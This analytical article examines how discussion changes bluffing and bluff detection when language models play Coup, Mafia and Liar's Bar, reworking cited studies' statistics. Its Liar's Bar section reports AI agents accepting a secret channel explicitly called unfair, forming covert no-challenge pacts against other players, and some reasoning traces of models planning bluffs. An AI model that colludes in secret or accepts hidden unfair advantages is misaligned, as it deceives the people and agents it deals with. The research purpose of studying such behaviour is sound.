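# How discussion before a challenge changes deception and detection in language model games

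## Why talk before a challenge could help liars or catch them

In bluffing games and hidden-role games, some players do better by deceiving the others. In a bluffing game, such as Coup or liar's dice, players make claims about cards or dice that only they can see. The claims may be false, and anyone who doubts one can challenge it. In a hidden-role game, such as Mafia or the nearly identical Werewolf, a secret minority works against a majority that tries to find its members and vote them out. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models play both kinds of game against one another. This appeals to them because the games record both what each player knew and what it said, so they can identify many lies without guessing.

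In most of these games, players explain themselves and accuse each other before anyone challenges a claim or calls a vote. Researchers can also have the same models play without talking, and compare the two versions to measure how discussion affects lying and the detection of lies. It is not obvious beforehand whether discussion should increase or decrease either one, and a little arithmetic helps show why.

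### One turn of each game

In Coup, every player starts with two face-down character cards, and each character allows a particular action. On her turn, Ana says she is using the Duke, which lets her take three coins. She may or may not hold a Duke. If nobody objects, she takes the coins and her cards stay face down. If Ben challenges her, she must show the Duke or lose a card. If she shows it, Ben loses a card. A player who runs out of cards is out of the game. These are the rules Saba Imran gave to a group of language models. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses a simpler two-player game in which one player puts cards face down and announces their rank. A program marks the claim as deceptive if the rank and the cards differ, so no human has to judge whether the speaker sounded honest.

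In a seven-player game of Mafia, two players are mafia and five are villagers, one of whom is a detective. At night the mafia members, who know each other, remove a villager, and the detective picks one player and privately learns whether that player is mafia. During the day, Carla says that she is the detective and that Dev is mafia. Dev says that he is the detective and that Carla is lying. The players can't check these claims by turning over a card. They argue and vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Everybody learns which side that player was on only after the player leaves.

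The natural score for the majority in such a game is vote accuracy, the share of its votes that name a member of the hidden minority. This score has to be compared with chance. After the first night, six players remain, two of them mafia. A villager who votes at random picks one of the five others and is right 40% of the time, so a vote accuracy of 40% shows no detection in this game. If only one of the six were mafia, 40% would be twice the chance rate.

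### Four measures that come apart

Four measures of bluffing games are easy to confuse. The deception rate is how often agents bluff, measured here as the share of claims that are false. The challenge rate is the share of all claims, or of false claims only, that someone challenges. Challenge accuracy is the share of challenges that target a false claim. Bluff success is the share of false claims that no one challenges.

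Some invented numbers show how differently these can change. Each row has 100 claims. A "blind" challenger picks claims without regard to whether they are true.

| Case | False claims | Challenges | Challenges that hit a bluff | Challenge accuracy | Bluff success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 40 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 75% |
| Blind, challenging more | 40 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 60% |
| Able to tell bluffs apart | 40 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
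| Blind, facing fewer bluffs | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20% | 75% |

Challengers in the second row are no better at detecting lies than those in the first. They only challenge more often, which lowers bluff success from 75% to 60% while accuracy stays at 40%. Someone who saw only the bluff success figures would wrongly conclude that detection had improved. In the last row, accuracy is half what it was in the first because there are fewer lies to catch, which could be mistaken for worse detection even though the challengers behave exactly as before. A change in challenge accuracy therefore means little without the deception rate, as does a change in bluff success without the challenge rate. Imran gives a similar warning about the Coup results, noting that a model's challenge win rate doesn't account for how aggressively it challenges.

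### When a challenge pays

Suppose a player thinks a claim is false with probability p. A correct challenge gains G and a wrong one loses L, in whatever units the player cares about (the chance of winning the game, say). The challenge is worth making on average when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G).

If a right challenge gains as much as a wrong one loses, a player should challenge when a bluff is more than 50% likely. This is roughly the case in a two-player game where each side stakes one card. The threshold rises with more players, because the challenger alone bears the loss from a wrong challenge, while everyone still in the game benefits when a bluffer is caught. Imran says that a successful challenger in Coup gets no personal benefit. Taken literally, that would put the threshold at 100%, and nobody should ever challenge. If the challenger values an opponent's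 lost card at a fifth of one of her own, the threshold is 1/1.2, or 83%.

One reasoning trace in Imran shows the same trade-off. GPT-5, down to its last card, was deciding whether to challenge a claim to hold an Ambassador. It estimated about a 37% chance that a random two-card hand contains one, so on those odds alone the claim was more likely false than true. But it let the claim pass, in large part because a wrong challenge would have knocked it out of the game.

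The value of p depends partly on the cards. Coup has 15 cards, three of each character. If Ben can see four of them (his own two and two that lie face up) and none is a Duke, the 11 cards he can't see include all three Dukes. Ana holds two of those 11, so the chance that neither is a Duke is 8/11 × 7/10 = 28/55, or about 51%.

Talk enters as further evidence, and the rule for handling it is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

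posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds that Ana is bluffing are 28 to 27. To update them, we multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how often bluffers say a given thing divided by how often truthful players say it. Suppose 90% of truthful players add "I do have it" after making a claim, but only 60% of bluffers do. If Ana says it, the ratio is 60/90, the odds fall to about 0.69, and the probability that she is bluffing falls from 51% to 41%. If she doesn't, the ratio is 40/10, the odds rise to about 4.1, and the probability rises to 81%, so leaving out even a weak reassurance can be strong evidence of bluffing.

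Talk can make liars more successful and the challenger more accurate at the same time. Suppose Ben challenges when the chance of a bluff is above 50%, and he faces 55 claims like Ana's, 28 of them false. Without messages, each claim has a 51% chance of being a bluff, so he challenges them all. His challenges are correct 51% of the time, no bluff survives, and he comes out one card ahead. With messages, he challenges only the players who keep quiet. His accuracy rises to 81% and he comes out 8.5 cards ahead, but 60% of the bluffs now succeed. If his threshold were 83%, neither a reassurance nor its absence would make a bluff seem likely enough to challenge, so talk would not change his decisions.

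The 51% is also only a base rate. It is the chance that a random hand has no Duke, but players choose when to claim one. If everyone with a Duke claims it but only half of those without one do, a claim is evidence that the player has the card. The odds of a bluff then fall from 28:27 to 14:27, or a 34% chance, so a model that only counts cards will challenge too often.

### Cheap talk

A more serious weakness of the 90% and 60% figures is that players can change their behavior. There is no penalty for saying "I do have it", so once bluffers notice that silence draws challenges, they will all say it. When bluffers and truthful players say it equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Ben's estimate returns to 51%.

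Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines them as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. In its running example, an employer must give Sally, who knows her own ability, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. Her message is "self-signalling" because she wants the employer to believe it exactly when it is true. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, a low-ability Sally will make the same claim as a high-ability one, so the employer learns nothing about her ability from it.

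*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which started this literature, studies a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. For instance, Sally might want to seem somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job far beyond her. She can't credibly state her exact ability, because she would exaggerate it and the employer would discount what she said, but she can credibly give a rough indication. In the standard textbook version, ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and Sally wants the employer to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Then "low" can credibly mean anything under 0.3 and "high" anything over it. The employer takes "low" to mean 0.15 on average and "high" to mean 0.65. If Sally's ability is exactly 0.3, she wants the employer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both averages. If her ability is lower,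 she prefers to say "low" because "high" would exaggerate it too much. The more she wants to exaggerate, the vaguer the messages have to be, and from a bias of 0.25 upwards they carry no information.

A bluffing game for two is at the bad end of this range, or even past it. Ana most wants Ben to believe "I do have it" when she doesn't have it. If she had a real Duke, she would be happy for Ben to challenge, since he would lose a card. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general result for a zero-sum game, where the speaker's and listener's payoffs are exactly opposed. In every equilibrium, both get what they would get if the speaker's words carried no information. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.) To see why, let v be what the listener can expect from the silent game when both play it well. With talk added, he can ignore every word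 and play as before, so he gets at least v. The speaker can make her words independent of her cards and play as before, so he gets at most v, and therefore exactly v, as he would without the talk.

This result is strong, but it applies only to players who reason well and know each other's habits. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should, and that listeners start from the literal meaning of a sentence before they ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Models trained on human writing may well have learned the same credulity, in which case a plain denial can work on them when it shouldn't. They might equally have learned the human reluctance to lie. The theorem also no longer applies when there is a third player, because that player's interests are seldom the exact opposite of the claimant's. The third player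 may be content to see a bluff succeed against whoever is in the lead.

### What a majority can pool

Talk can be useful in hidden-role games, even though they are zero-sum between the two teams. The short proof that talk is worthless doesn't apply here, because the minority can babble but can't make the majority babble, and the majority's members have information to share with one another. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, describe the difficulty as sharing information with teammates but not with adversaries, when any adversary can pose as a teammate. They assume the worst case, in which the minority knows the majority's strategy in advance. Otherwise the majority could settle the game in the first round by exchanging a prearranged passphrase to identify one another.

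How much discussion helps villagers depends heavily on how much information they have to pool. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) began with a version of the game that has no detective, so no villager knows anything about anyone else. Mafia members can copy anything villagers do to look innocent, so the villagers can't do better than voting out a random player each day. They still use discussion to agree on that player. Everyone announces a number at the same moment, so that no mafia member can wait to hear the others and then steer the sum, which determines who is voted out. In the paper's simulations, a mafia wins half the time against this strategy with only about 0.64 times the square root of the number of players, or about 64 members among 10,000.

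Adding a single detective changes this, because the mafia then keeps a real chance of winning only if it makes up a fixed share of the population, however large the population gets. Braverman and colleagues prove this with a strategy in which the detective secretly collects the names of players he has found innocent, sends those players the list in encrypted form, and asks the town to vote him out. His death proves that he was the detective, so the listed villagers know the list is genuine and can coordinate their votes much as the mafia does at night. If several players claim to be the detective, the town eliminates all of them, so a mafia member has no reason to make the claim.

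Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, has since worked out provably optimal play for one mafia member against one detective. The players combine their opening messages cryptographically so that nobody can tell who sent which. The detective can therefore share information without revealing himself to the mafia member, who would kill him that night. His message fixes a secret random order of the other players. The town votes them out from the front of the order while he investigates from the back, so the town doesn't waste votes on players he has already cleared. If the mafia member also sends a detective message, the town sees two, works out who sent them, and votes out one sender on each of the first two days. With five or more players, the mafia member is then certain to lose, and with three or four he does no better than if he had posed as a villager.

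These results show that talk can greatly help a majority that has information to share. They are weaker evidence about talk in plain English, because both strategies rely on encryption, and Carminati and colleagues expect optimal play in such games to look nothing like natural conversation. When the detective can only speak openly, Braverman and colleagues can still guarantee the villagers some chance against a mafia of up to 1/72 of the players, but the guaranteed chance is small. They prove only that the detective has a probability above 1/108 of surviving long enough to publish a list of innocents who outnumber everyone else. Carla has no signature to attach when she announces to everyone that she is the detective, so how much the others should believe her depends on how often mafia members make the same claim.

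That leaves two opposite predictions for language model agents. If the agents tend to believe each other, every deceiver can use talk, without penalty, to push suspicion below the threshold for a challenge or a vote, and more deception should survive than in the silent game. If they compare what they separately know and notice when someone's story doesn't fit, talk should expose more deceivers than silence does, especially in games where an agent has seen relevant evidence.

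## Coup: public comments attached to each claim

In Imran's experiment, language models played 53 games of Coup, some with public comments and some without. Bluffs succeeded less often when the models could comment, which favors the second prediction, that talk helps the listeners. But the comments were a limited form of discussion, and the evidence for the difference is weaker than the write-up suggests.

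### Who can challenge, and who pays

The Duke is one of five characters in Coup. The Captain steals two coins from another player, the Assassin pays three coins to make another player lose a card, and the Ambassador exchanges cards with the deck. The Contessa can only block an assassination. A Captain or an Ambassador can also block a theft, and a Duke can block "foreign aid", which lets any player take two coins without claiming a character. A player can pay seven coins to launch a coup, which makes the target lose a card and which nobody can block or challenge. A player who starts a turn with ten or more coins must launch a coup.

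Blocks are claims too. If Ana says she is a Captain and steals from Ben, Ben can say he is also a Captain to block her, and both may be lying. Any player can challenge either claim, including players not involved in the theft. A player who proves a claim by showing the card then shuffles it into the deck and draws another, so the other players no longer know which card that player holds.

Only the challenger is penalized for a wrong challenge, so at a table of six a challenge needs better than even odds. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) describes a program that advises a player when to challenge. For most claims, its threshold is a 75% chance of a bluff, which amounts to assuming that a wrong challenge hurts the challenger three times as much as a right one helps. The threshold drops to 65% when only two players are left. Huynh chose these values by hand, so they may be some way from optimal.

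Bluffers can exploit the risk a challenger faces. In one of Imran's logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro faced an assassination and had no Contessa. It reasoned that the attacker, who had one card left, was unlikely to risk a challenge, and it blocked with the comment "I have a Contessa. You're not getting rid of me that easily, player6." It also reasoned that bluffing added no risk, since it would lose one card whether it gave in or was caught lying. Under the published rules this is wrong for a player with two cards, who, as Huynh notes, loses one card for the failed bluff and the other to the assassination. The rules Imran wrote for the models omit that double loss, which makes such bluffs look safer than they are in the ordinary game.

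Bystanders sometimes want a bluff to succeed. In another log, Gemini 2.5 Pro let a false Assassin claim pass because the target had six coins, one short of a coup, and was the biggest threat to Gemini's chances of winning. Gemini preferred to let its opponents weaken each other. The theorem that talk is worthless between two opponents doesn't cover a six-player game, because third parties can have interests like this.

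### How the models could talk

Imran chose Coup over Mafia because Mafia forces some players to lie, while Coup lets players choose whether to lie. *Strategy Masking* (2025) had already used Coup to study lying, but in agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Khoj's *LLM Coup*, the public code repository for Imran's project, lists as a drawback of the game that a player can get fairly far by playing honestly.

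The six players were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the games took place in August 2025 or later. Each model saw its own cards, a log of past moves and a reminder of the rules. Imran marked the character actions in that reminder as ones the models could bluff, so we can't tell from the games how often a model would think of lying unprompted.

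For each decision, a model filled in a structured form (a "tool call") with its move and its private reasoning. The other players never saw the reasoning, and the model couldn't read it later. In the games with discussion, the form also had a field for a public comment, which the model could use to explain a move, back up a bluff or taunt the others.

A player could therefore speak only when it had a move to make. If Ben doubted Ana, he couldn't question her and hear the answer before deciding whether to challenge. They also couldn't bargain, as a smuggler and an inspector can over a bribe in the game Sheriff of Nottingham. The silent games also contained many claims, because taking three coins as the Duke is itself a claim. The experiment therefore measures how much a comment adds to a claim that everybody has already heard. A comment that only repeats the claim, as with the Contessa, probably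 adds little.

Some comments went much further than that. After losing a challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro told the table: "Since both of my cards are Assassins, I'll lose one of them." Any player who believed this knew its last card and could safely challenge its claim to any other character until it drew a new one. GPT-5 mini, holding only an Ambassador, announced that it was "claiming Captain" to steal two coins, which Imran calls a seemingly obvious bluff that almost went unchallenged. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly stated facts, while Claude Sonnet 4 revealed little about its cards and used its comments to taunt.

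Players could remember earlier comments, but a model could no longer read the reasoning behind what it had said a few rounds before, so it could contradict itself. Imran lists such contradictions among the possible causes of failed bluffs. They seem the most plausible way for a one-line comment field to help challengers, though Imran doesn't count how often they happened.

### What changed when the models could comment

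Imran reports that models were 7.4% more likely to bluff successfully with discussion off. Some models bluffed more often without discussion and others less. Failed bluffs were much more common with discussion on. Games with discussion lasted one or two rounds longer on average, and players were more likely to be eliminated by a coup or an assassination. Without discussion, a larger share of eliminations came from failed challenges.

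The rise in failed bluffs doesn't imply the "more honest game play" that Imran infers from it. If the models bluffed about as often as before, they were about as dishonest, and the others caught them more often. The rise in failed bluffs and the 7.4% drop in bluff success are probably two measures of the same change. If comments lowered bluff success from 77.4% to 70%, for example, the share of bluffs that fail would rise from 22.6% to 30%, which is about a third more failed bluffs with no change in honesty. The number of failed bluffs per game may have risen further because the games were longer and gave the models more chances to lie.

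Imran suspects that more bluffs failed because discussion interfered with the models' ability to judge risk. Imran also considers that bluffs may have been safer in the silent games, but doubts it because pickier bluffers should bluff less often. However, a model could bluff equally often and still pick worse moments, such as claiming a Captain when two Captains already lie face up, so the frequency of bluffing can't rule out that the silent games had safer bluffs.

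The change might also come from the challengers, who could have become better at spotting bluffs or just more likely to challenge. In the silent games, they catch about 23 of every 100 bluffs. If they also make 20 wrong challenges, 53% of their challenges are correct. With comments, they catch 30 of every 100 bluffs. If they still make 20 wrong challenges, their accuracy rises to 60%. If they make 27, their accuracy stays at 53% and they are only challenging more.

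The elimination figures suggest better judgment, provided that "failing a challenge" means making a wrong one. Every six-player game ends with exactly five players out, so a smaller share of eliminations from failed challenges also means fewer of them per game. Imran suggests that the comments either helped models work out what the others held or made them more cautious. The first explanation fits better, because greater caution should have let more bluffs through, and fewer got through. However, Imran's category may also include bluffers who lost a challenge. If it does, the smaller share is hard to reconcile with the rise in failed bluffs, unless most of the bluffers who were caught still had two cards.

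Imran gives two opposite explanations for the length of the games. One passage implies that games with discussion were longer because talking reduced aggression. Another suggests that models played more conservatively when they could not talk. The second may be a slip, since conservative play should make games longer and the games without discussion were shorter. In any case, game length is weak evidence about lying. The players start with 12 cards in total and the winner keeps one or two, so every game uses up ten or eleven. Each challenge, coup or successful assassination makes a player lose a card. In a longer game, players lose cards more slowly, which could be due to fewer challenges, fewer attacks or more turns spent collecting coins.

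Claude Opus 4 stands out for never getting away with a bluff when discussion was on, and it did poorly without discussion too. Imran attributes this to the model overreacting to threats and claiming a card it didn't have, against the odds, to save a few coins. In one log, it tried to block a theft by falsely claiming to have the Captain, reasoning that the others might hesitate after seeing several challenges fail. Claude Sonnet 4 challenged anyway, with its last card at stake, and won.

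The fact that Opus never bluffed successfully in the games with comments means more if it tried many times. If it bluffed five times, a true success rate as high as 45% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. If it bluffed 20 times, the same would be true of a rate as high as 14%. Imran also noticed Opus after looking at six models, and a bad run is more likely in at least one of six models than in any particular one.

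### Challenges that never entered the statistics

When several players wanted to challenge the same claim, Imran's program picked one of them at random and left the others out of the challenge statistics. In one logged case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a single card left, took three coins as the Duke, and both Claude models decided to challenge. Other players had shown Dukes earlier in the game and shuffled them back, and both Claudes reasoned as if this made another Duke very unlikely. But each Claude could see six cards, its own two and four face-up ones, none of them a Duke, so all three Dukes were still among the nine cards it couldn't see. Gemini therefore had a one-in-three chance of holding a Duke, which made a bluff about 67% likely, below Huynh's 75% threshold. A bluff was even less likely if players who have a Duke claim it more readily than players who don't.

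The program picked Opus to challenge Gemini's claim to have a Duke. Gemini showed the Duke, and Opus lost a card. Sonnet had made the same mistake, but its challenge record didn't suffer because the program hadn't picked it.

GPT-5 mini stayed out of that challenge, but it confused its chances of winning and losing. It estimated about a 27% chance that Gemini had a Duke, then gave 73% as its own chance of losing the challenge, when that would have been its chance of winning. Imran praises the GPT-5 models for working out probabilities and says that nobody has yet checked their accuracy. The same log also lists two cards in the deck, although the hands and face-up cards add up to 12, which should leave three. The error may be only in the printout, but a missing card would matter because players count cards.

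The dropped challenges might still distort the challenge win rates in a large sample, though Imran expects them to stop mattering. More games would reduce random error, but a claim that several players doubt is probably false more often than a claim that only one doubts, and the win rates give both the same weight. If comments lead the players to suspect the same opponent, the program also drops more challenges in the games with discussion. Imran reports a similar pattern for attacks, which seemed to converge on particular players when the models could talk. The dropped challenges don't affect the 7.4%, because a bluff fails no matter who challenges it.

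Challenge win rates depend on how often opponents lie, so they would be hard to compare between conditions even if every challenge were counted. Huynh ran the same advisor against two groups of scripted opponents and scored it from 0 to 1, combining the share of its challenges that were right with the share of bluffs it caught. The advisor scored 0.56 against an aggressive group and 0.28 against a mostly honest one.

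### How many bluffs the comparison needs

Imran's text gives neither the number of bluffs nor a margin of error for the 7.4%. It also leaves open whether bluff success differed by 7.4 percentage points or by 7.4% of its own value. One can still ask how many bluffs it would take to detect a difference of that size. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each condition is

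n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If bluffs succeed 70% of the time with comments and 77.4% without, this comes to

n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.175) / 0.0055 ≈ 550.

The 70% is an assumption, and the answer depends on it a good deal.

| Bluff success with comments | Bluff success without | Bluffs needed in each condition |
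|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.4% | 710 |
| 70% | 77.4% | 550 |
| 90% | 97.4% | 165 |
| 70% | 75.2% (7.4% as a relative increase) | 1,160 |

Evidence from human players gives little help in choosing a row. Yang, Shi and Han (2026), in *Player Psychology and Decision-Making in the Card Game COUP*, recorded eight sessions with ten people who had never played before. They avoided bluffing when they could, and their bluffs failed more often than they succeeded. The first row would be the closest if the models were like these novices, but there is no particular reason to think they were.

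For each condition to have 550 bluffs, the 53 games would have to contain 1,100, or about 21 a game. Players would have to average three or four bluffs each, including those who go out early, in a game that doesn't reward lying very much. If there were instead five bluffs a game and the games were split evenly, each condition would have about 130 bluffs, and the 95% interval around a difference of 7.4 points would run from about −3 to +18. That range would include comments having no effect, or even helping the bluffers slightly.

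The calculation also treats every bluff as independent, so it underestimates how many are needed. Bluffs in the same game share the same players, deal and history, and one exposed lie can make everyone more suspicious for the rest of the game. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of bluffs per game and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a game. With 21 bluffs per game and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 2, and the required number rises from 550 to 1,100 in each condition.

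Comparisons between individual models are even less reliable. Each game has one winner, so 53 games give an average of about nine wins per model, or four or five in each condition if the games were split evenly. Imran was surprised that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to beat GPT-5 mini in games without discussion, but one or two games could account for that.

Imran dealt the cards at random and doesn't mention replaying any deals. Playing each deal twice with the same models in the same seats, once with the comment field and once without, would remove some of the luck from the comparison. The write-up doesn't report the number of bluffs in each condition or a margin of error for the 7.4%. Anyone can work out both from the raw logs, which Khoj has put online and which include every player's hidden cards.

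## Liar's Bar: a private channel between two players

In Coup, everyone could read the comments, and Imran found that fewer bluffs succeeded when players could comment. In Liar's Bar, another bluffing game, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, let two of the four players write to each other in secret. The two promised not to challenge each other, and the share of claims they challenged fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. Talk protected liars here because the only player who could expose them had promised not to. But the promise doesn't easily explain the whole fall, and the pair probably gained many of their extra points just by challenging less.

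### One possible challenger for each claim

In this version of the game, four players each hold five cards from a deck of eight kings, eight queens, eight aces and four jokers. Every round has a target card, such as the king. A player puts one to three cards face down and declares that they are all kings, with jokers counting as kings. Only the next player may challenge. If any of the cards is false, the player who put them down loses the challenge; otherwise the challenger does. The round then ends and the survivors get new hands.

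Whoever loses a challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. The cylinder advances one chamber with each pull, so the risk of elimination is one in six on a player's first pull, one in five on the second and one in four on the third, and elimination is certain by the sixth.

A game ends when one player is left, but the player with the most points wins, even if that player went out early. A player earns two points for making a correct challenge, letting an honest claim pass, or emptying their hand before anyone challenges. A player loses one point for a wrong challenge they survive, and two for being eliminated. Survivors get a point whenever another player goes out, and the last two players get bonuses of three and two points.

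Zeng and Rudzicz also fixed every hand at two target cards, one joker and two others. A player can put down three cards truthfully but must lie about the other two to empty the hand. This isn't in the rules that the models read.

### Playing without talk

*Social Behaviour and Strategic Adaptation of LLMs in Multiplayer Sequential Games* (2025) had already compared open models in Liar's Bar, where they played differently from one another from the start. Two of them, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed their strategies when they had the full history of the game and could communicate. This changed the scores significantly, mostly because of the communication.

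Zeng and Rudzicz measured such differences in silent games. The players were Mike (Mistral-7B), Luke (Llama-3-8B), Lily (Llama-3.1-8B) and Quinn (Qwen2.5-7B), all small models. Mike and Luke bluffed 47% of the time and challenged 96% of the time. Lily and Quinn bluffed more, about 60% of the time, and challenged only 57% of the time.

The paper defines the challenge rate as the fraction of rounds in which a player challenges the previous player's claim, but the reported rates don't fit that definition. A challenge ends the round, so the four players' rates could total at most 100%, and they total about 307%. The rate must instead be the share of times a player challenged a claim when they had to either accept or challenge it. On the same reading, the bluff rate is the share of a player's own plays that are false.

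A rate of 96% looks more like a habit than a judgment. Suppose Luke has not yet pulled the trigger and must decide about a claim by Mike. If the claim is false, a challenge earns him two points, plus a one-in-six chance of another point for Mike's elimination, which makes 13/6 on average. Letting it pass earns nothing. If the claim is true, a challenge costs him 7/6 on average and also the two points he would have earned by letting it pass, or 19/6 in all. The rule from Coup, that a challenge pays when p > L / (L + G), then gives

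p > (19/6) / (19/6 + 13/6) = 19/32 ≈ 59%.

Mike and Luke bluff less often than that, so challenging all their claims loses points. Against Lily and Quinn, challenging every claim roughly breaks even. The threshold is higher for a player who has already pulled the trigger or who values the points they could win later in the game.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It includes one example of a properly formatted decision, in which the player challenges because the other player seems to be bluffing, and small models often copy examples. But Lily and Quinn saw the same example and challenged much less, so it can't be the only cause.

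### What the agents were offered

Zeng and Rudzicz ran 50-game series under three conditions, with three runs of each. In the first, nothing changed during the series. In the second, Mike and Luke got the secret channel at game 20. In the third, they instead got a "secret strategic hint" at game 20, with instructions never to challenge each other and to challenge outsiders more aggressively. Lily and Quinn never learned that either tool existed.

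To open the private channel, an agent had to accept a tool and name a partner, who then had to accept the invitation. The standard offer described the channel as a way to "fight against other players" and explicitly called it unfair to them. To measure how readily models accept, the researchers repeated the offers many times outside the games. The four small models accepted all 4,000 offers and every invitation. Six of eight larger models also accepted all or nearly all of theirs, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. GPT-4.1 usually called the tool unfair while explaining why it accepted.

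The refusals depended on the wording. When the offer dropped the hostile language and the word "unfair", Claude accepted the channel every time, even though the text still said that the other players wouldn't know about it. Claude didn't accept everything offered in neutral language, since it accepted two harmless tools in only 0% and 37% of offers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model, accepted the unfair hint in an average of 68% of offers across several rewordings.

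A player that wants to use the channel doesn't always get a partner. GPT-4.1 chose Claude 70% of the time, but under the standard wording Claude turned down every invitation. The preference was also one-sided between Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the pair that played the games. Mistral-7B picked Llama-3-8B in 41% of its channel offers, while Llama-3-8B never picked Mistral-7B in 500 offers.

### Whose idea was the pact?

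The message analysis covers 31 games with the channel, the same number as one run contains from game 20 onwards. Mike and Luke sent 1,869 messages, an average of 60 per game. Zeng and Rudzicz searched these for set phrases. By this count, 79.6% of the messages revealed cards, 73.7% contained a promise not to challenge and 73.6% named a player to eliminate, but only 12.3% coordinated a particular bluff. Mike promised Luke, for example, "I will not challenge any of your plays no matter what happens."

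The counts measure wording, so they can't show whether a message was true or sensible. Luke once reported a hand of three aces, a queen and a joker, which no player could have held under the fixed mix of cards. Another time he suggested that the two of them "take down Lily and Luke", naming himself as a target. The patterns would still count the first message as sharing a hand and the second as choosing a target.

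Zeng and Rudzicz say that the agents came up with the promises themselves, without any prompt requesting them. The invitation to the partner makes this doubtful. The hint tool's version lists the partner's commitments, and the first is never to challenge the other player and always to protect that player's bluffs. The channel's invitation used the same template, with only the tool's name and list of benefits changed. If that description is exact, the invited player agreed to the pact before either player had sent a message. In one message, Luke confirms that he won't challenge Mike's next bluff "as per our alliance rules".

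The invitation also promised an "unbeatable advantage" and said the alliance would ensure that the partner's "source code survives". This wording put a good deal of pressure on agents whose choices were meant to be voluntary. The agents accepted and stopped challenging, but the experiment is weak evidence that a private channel alone would lead models to invent such a pact.

### How far the pact explains the fall

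The figures below are averages over the three runs. The last two columns come from the series in which nobody received a tool.

| | Before the channel (games 1–19) | With the channel (games 20–50) | No tool (games 1–19) | No tool (games 20–50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike and Luke: bluff rate | 43.9% | 51.4% | 46.6% | 46.5% |
| Mike and Luke: challenge rate | 97.6% | 30.7% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Mike and Luke: points per game | 10.3 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
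| Lily and Quinn: bluff rate | 60.5% | 60.0% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Lily and Quinn: challenge rate | 65.3% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| Lily and Quinn: points per game | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Mike and Luke's challenge rate fell by 67 percentage points with the channel and stayed flat without it, so the passage of time can't explain the fall. Cohen's d for the fall is −2.43, so the average dropped by nearly two and a half standard deviations, and an effect of 0.8 already counts as large. Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory because games in a series share a history and so aren't independent. This hardly matters for a change of this size, but it matters more for the bluff rate, which rose by only seven points.

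The published challenge rate covers claims by both partners and outsiders, which helps show how much the pact can explain. With four players in a circle, Luke may sit directly after Mike, or Mike after Luke, but not both. At least one of the two therefore always judges an outsider's claims, and both do if they sit opposite each other. When three players are left, one of the pair still judges an outsider. If the pair had kept their promise never to challenge each other and had gone on challenging outsiders as before, their average rate would have fallen to about 49%, half of 97.6%, but it fell to 31%.

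The rate may have fallen from 49% to 31% because Mike and Luke often outlasted the others, after which every claim came from a partner. They may also have become more lenient toward Lily and Quinn too. The games with the strategic hint suggest that leniency played some part. In those games, the pair was told to challenge outsiders more aggressively, and their rate fell only to 49.5%, almost exactly what strictly following the pact would produce. The comparison is loose because the pair in those games started from 85% and seating could differ.

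Greater leniency would be easy to explain. If Mike and Luke had been challenging out of habit, any large change to their prompts might have disrupted it, and the channel added both the partner's latest message and a banner announcing an alliance. One could test this by giving both players private messages unrelated to the game. The game logs should also make it possible to split their challenges by which player made the claim.

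The hint games also show that a pact can work without conversation. Mike and Luke could not write to each other in these games, but they still challenged far less, and their average score rose from 11.9 to 21.9 points. It rose about twice as much with the private channel. Part of that difference may be due to what they told each other, but the hint and the channel also came with different instructions.

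### Who gained and who lost

Mike and Luke's average score tripled with the channel, rising by 21.5 points, but survival can explain only a small part of the increase. If two players are always the last two left, the bonuses minus the elimination penalty give them 6 and 2 points, an average of 4. If they are always the first two out, they average −1.5. Going from the worst possible record to the best would therefore add only 5.5 points per game.

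At least 16 of those points must have come from events that can recur in a game, such as challenging correctly, letting an honest claim pass or emptying a hand. Since the pair challenged much less, the last two probably account for most of the gain. Fewer challenges also make rounds longer, which gives every player more chances to earn the two points for letting an honest claim pass.

Some of the gain had nothing to do with collusion. In the silent games, a player facing Mike or Luke would have averaged about 1.1 points per claim by always letting it pass and about 0.4 by always challenging on a first pull. Mike and Luke could therefore have raised their scores without a pact by challenging less. The experiment has no condition in which a player without a partner learns to do this, so its results can't show how much of the gain required a pact.

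The excluded players, Lily and Quinn, didn't lose points. They averaged 3.0 per game before the channel and 3.1 with it. Zeng and Rudzicz adopt a definition of collusion that requires the partners to gain and the others to lose. They find the loss by comparing the 3.1 with the 3.9 that Lily and Quinn averaged in the series without a tool. But Lily and Quinn were already about as far behind that series in the first 19 games, before the channel existed, so the gap must come from chance differences between the runs.

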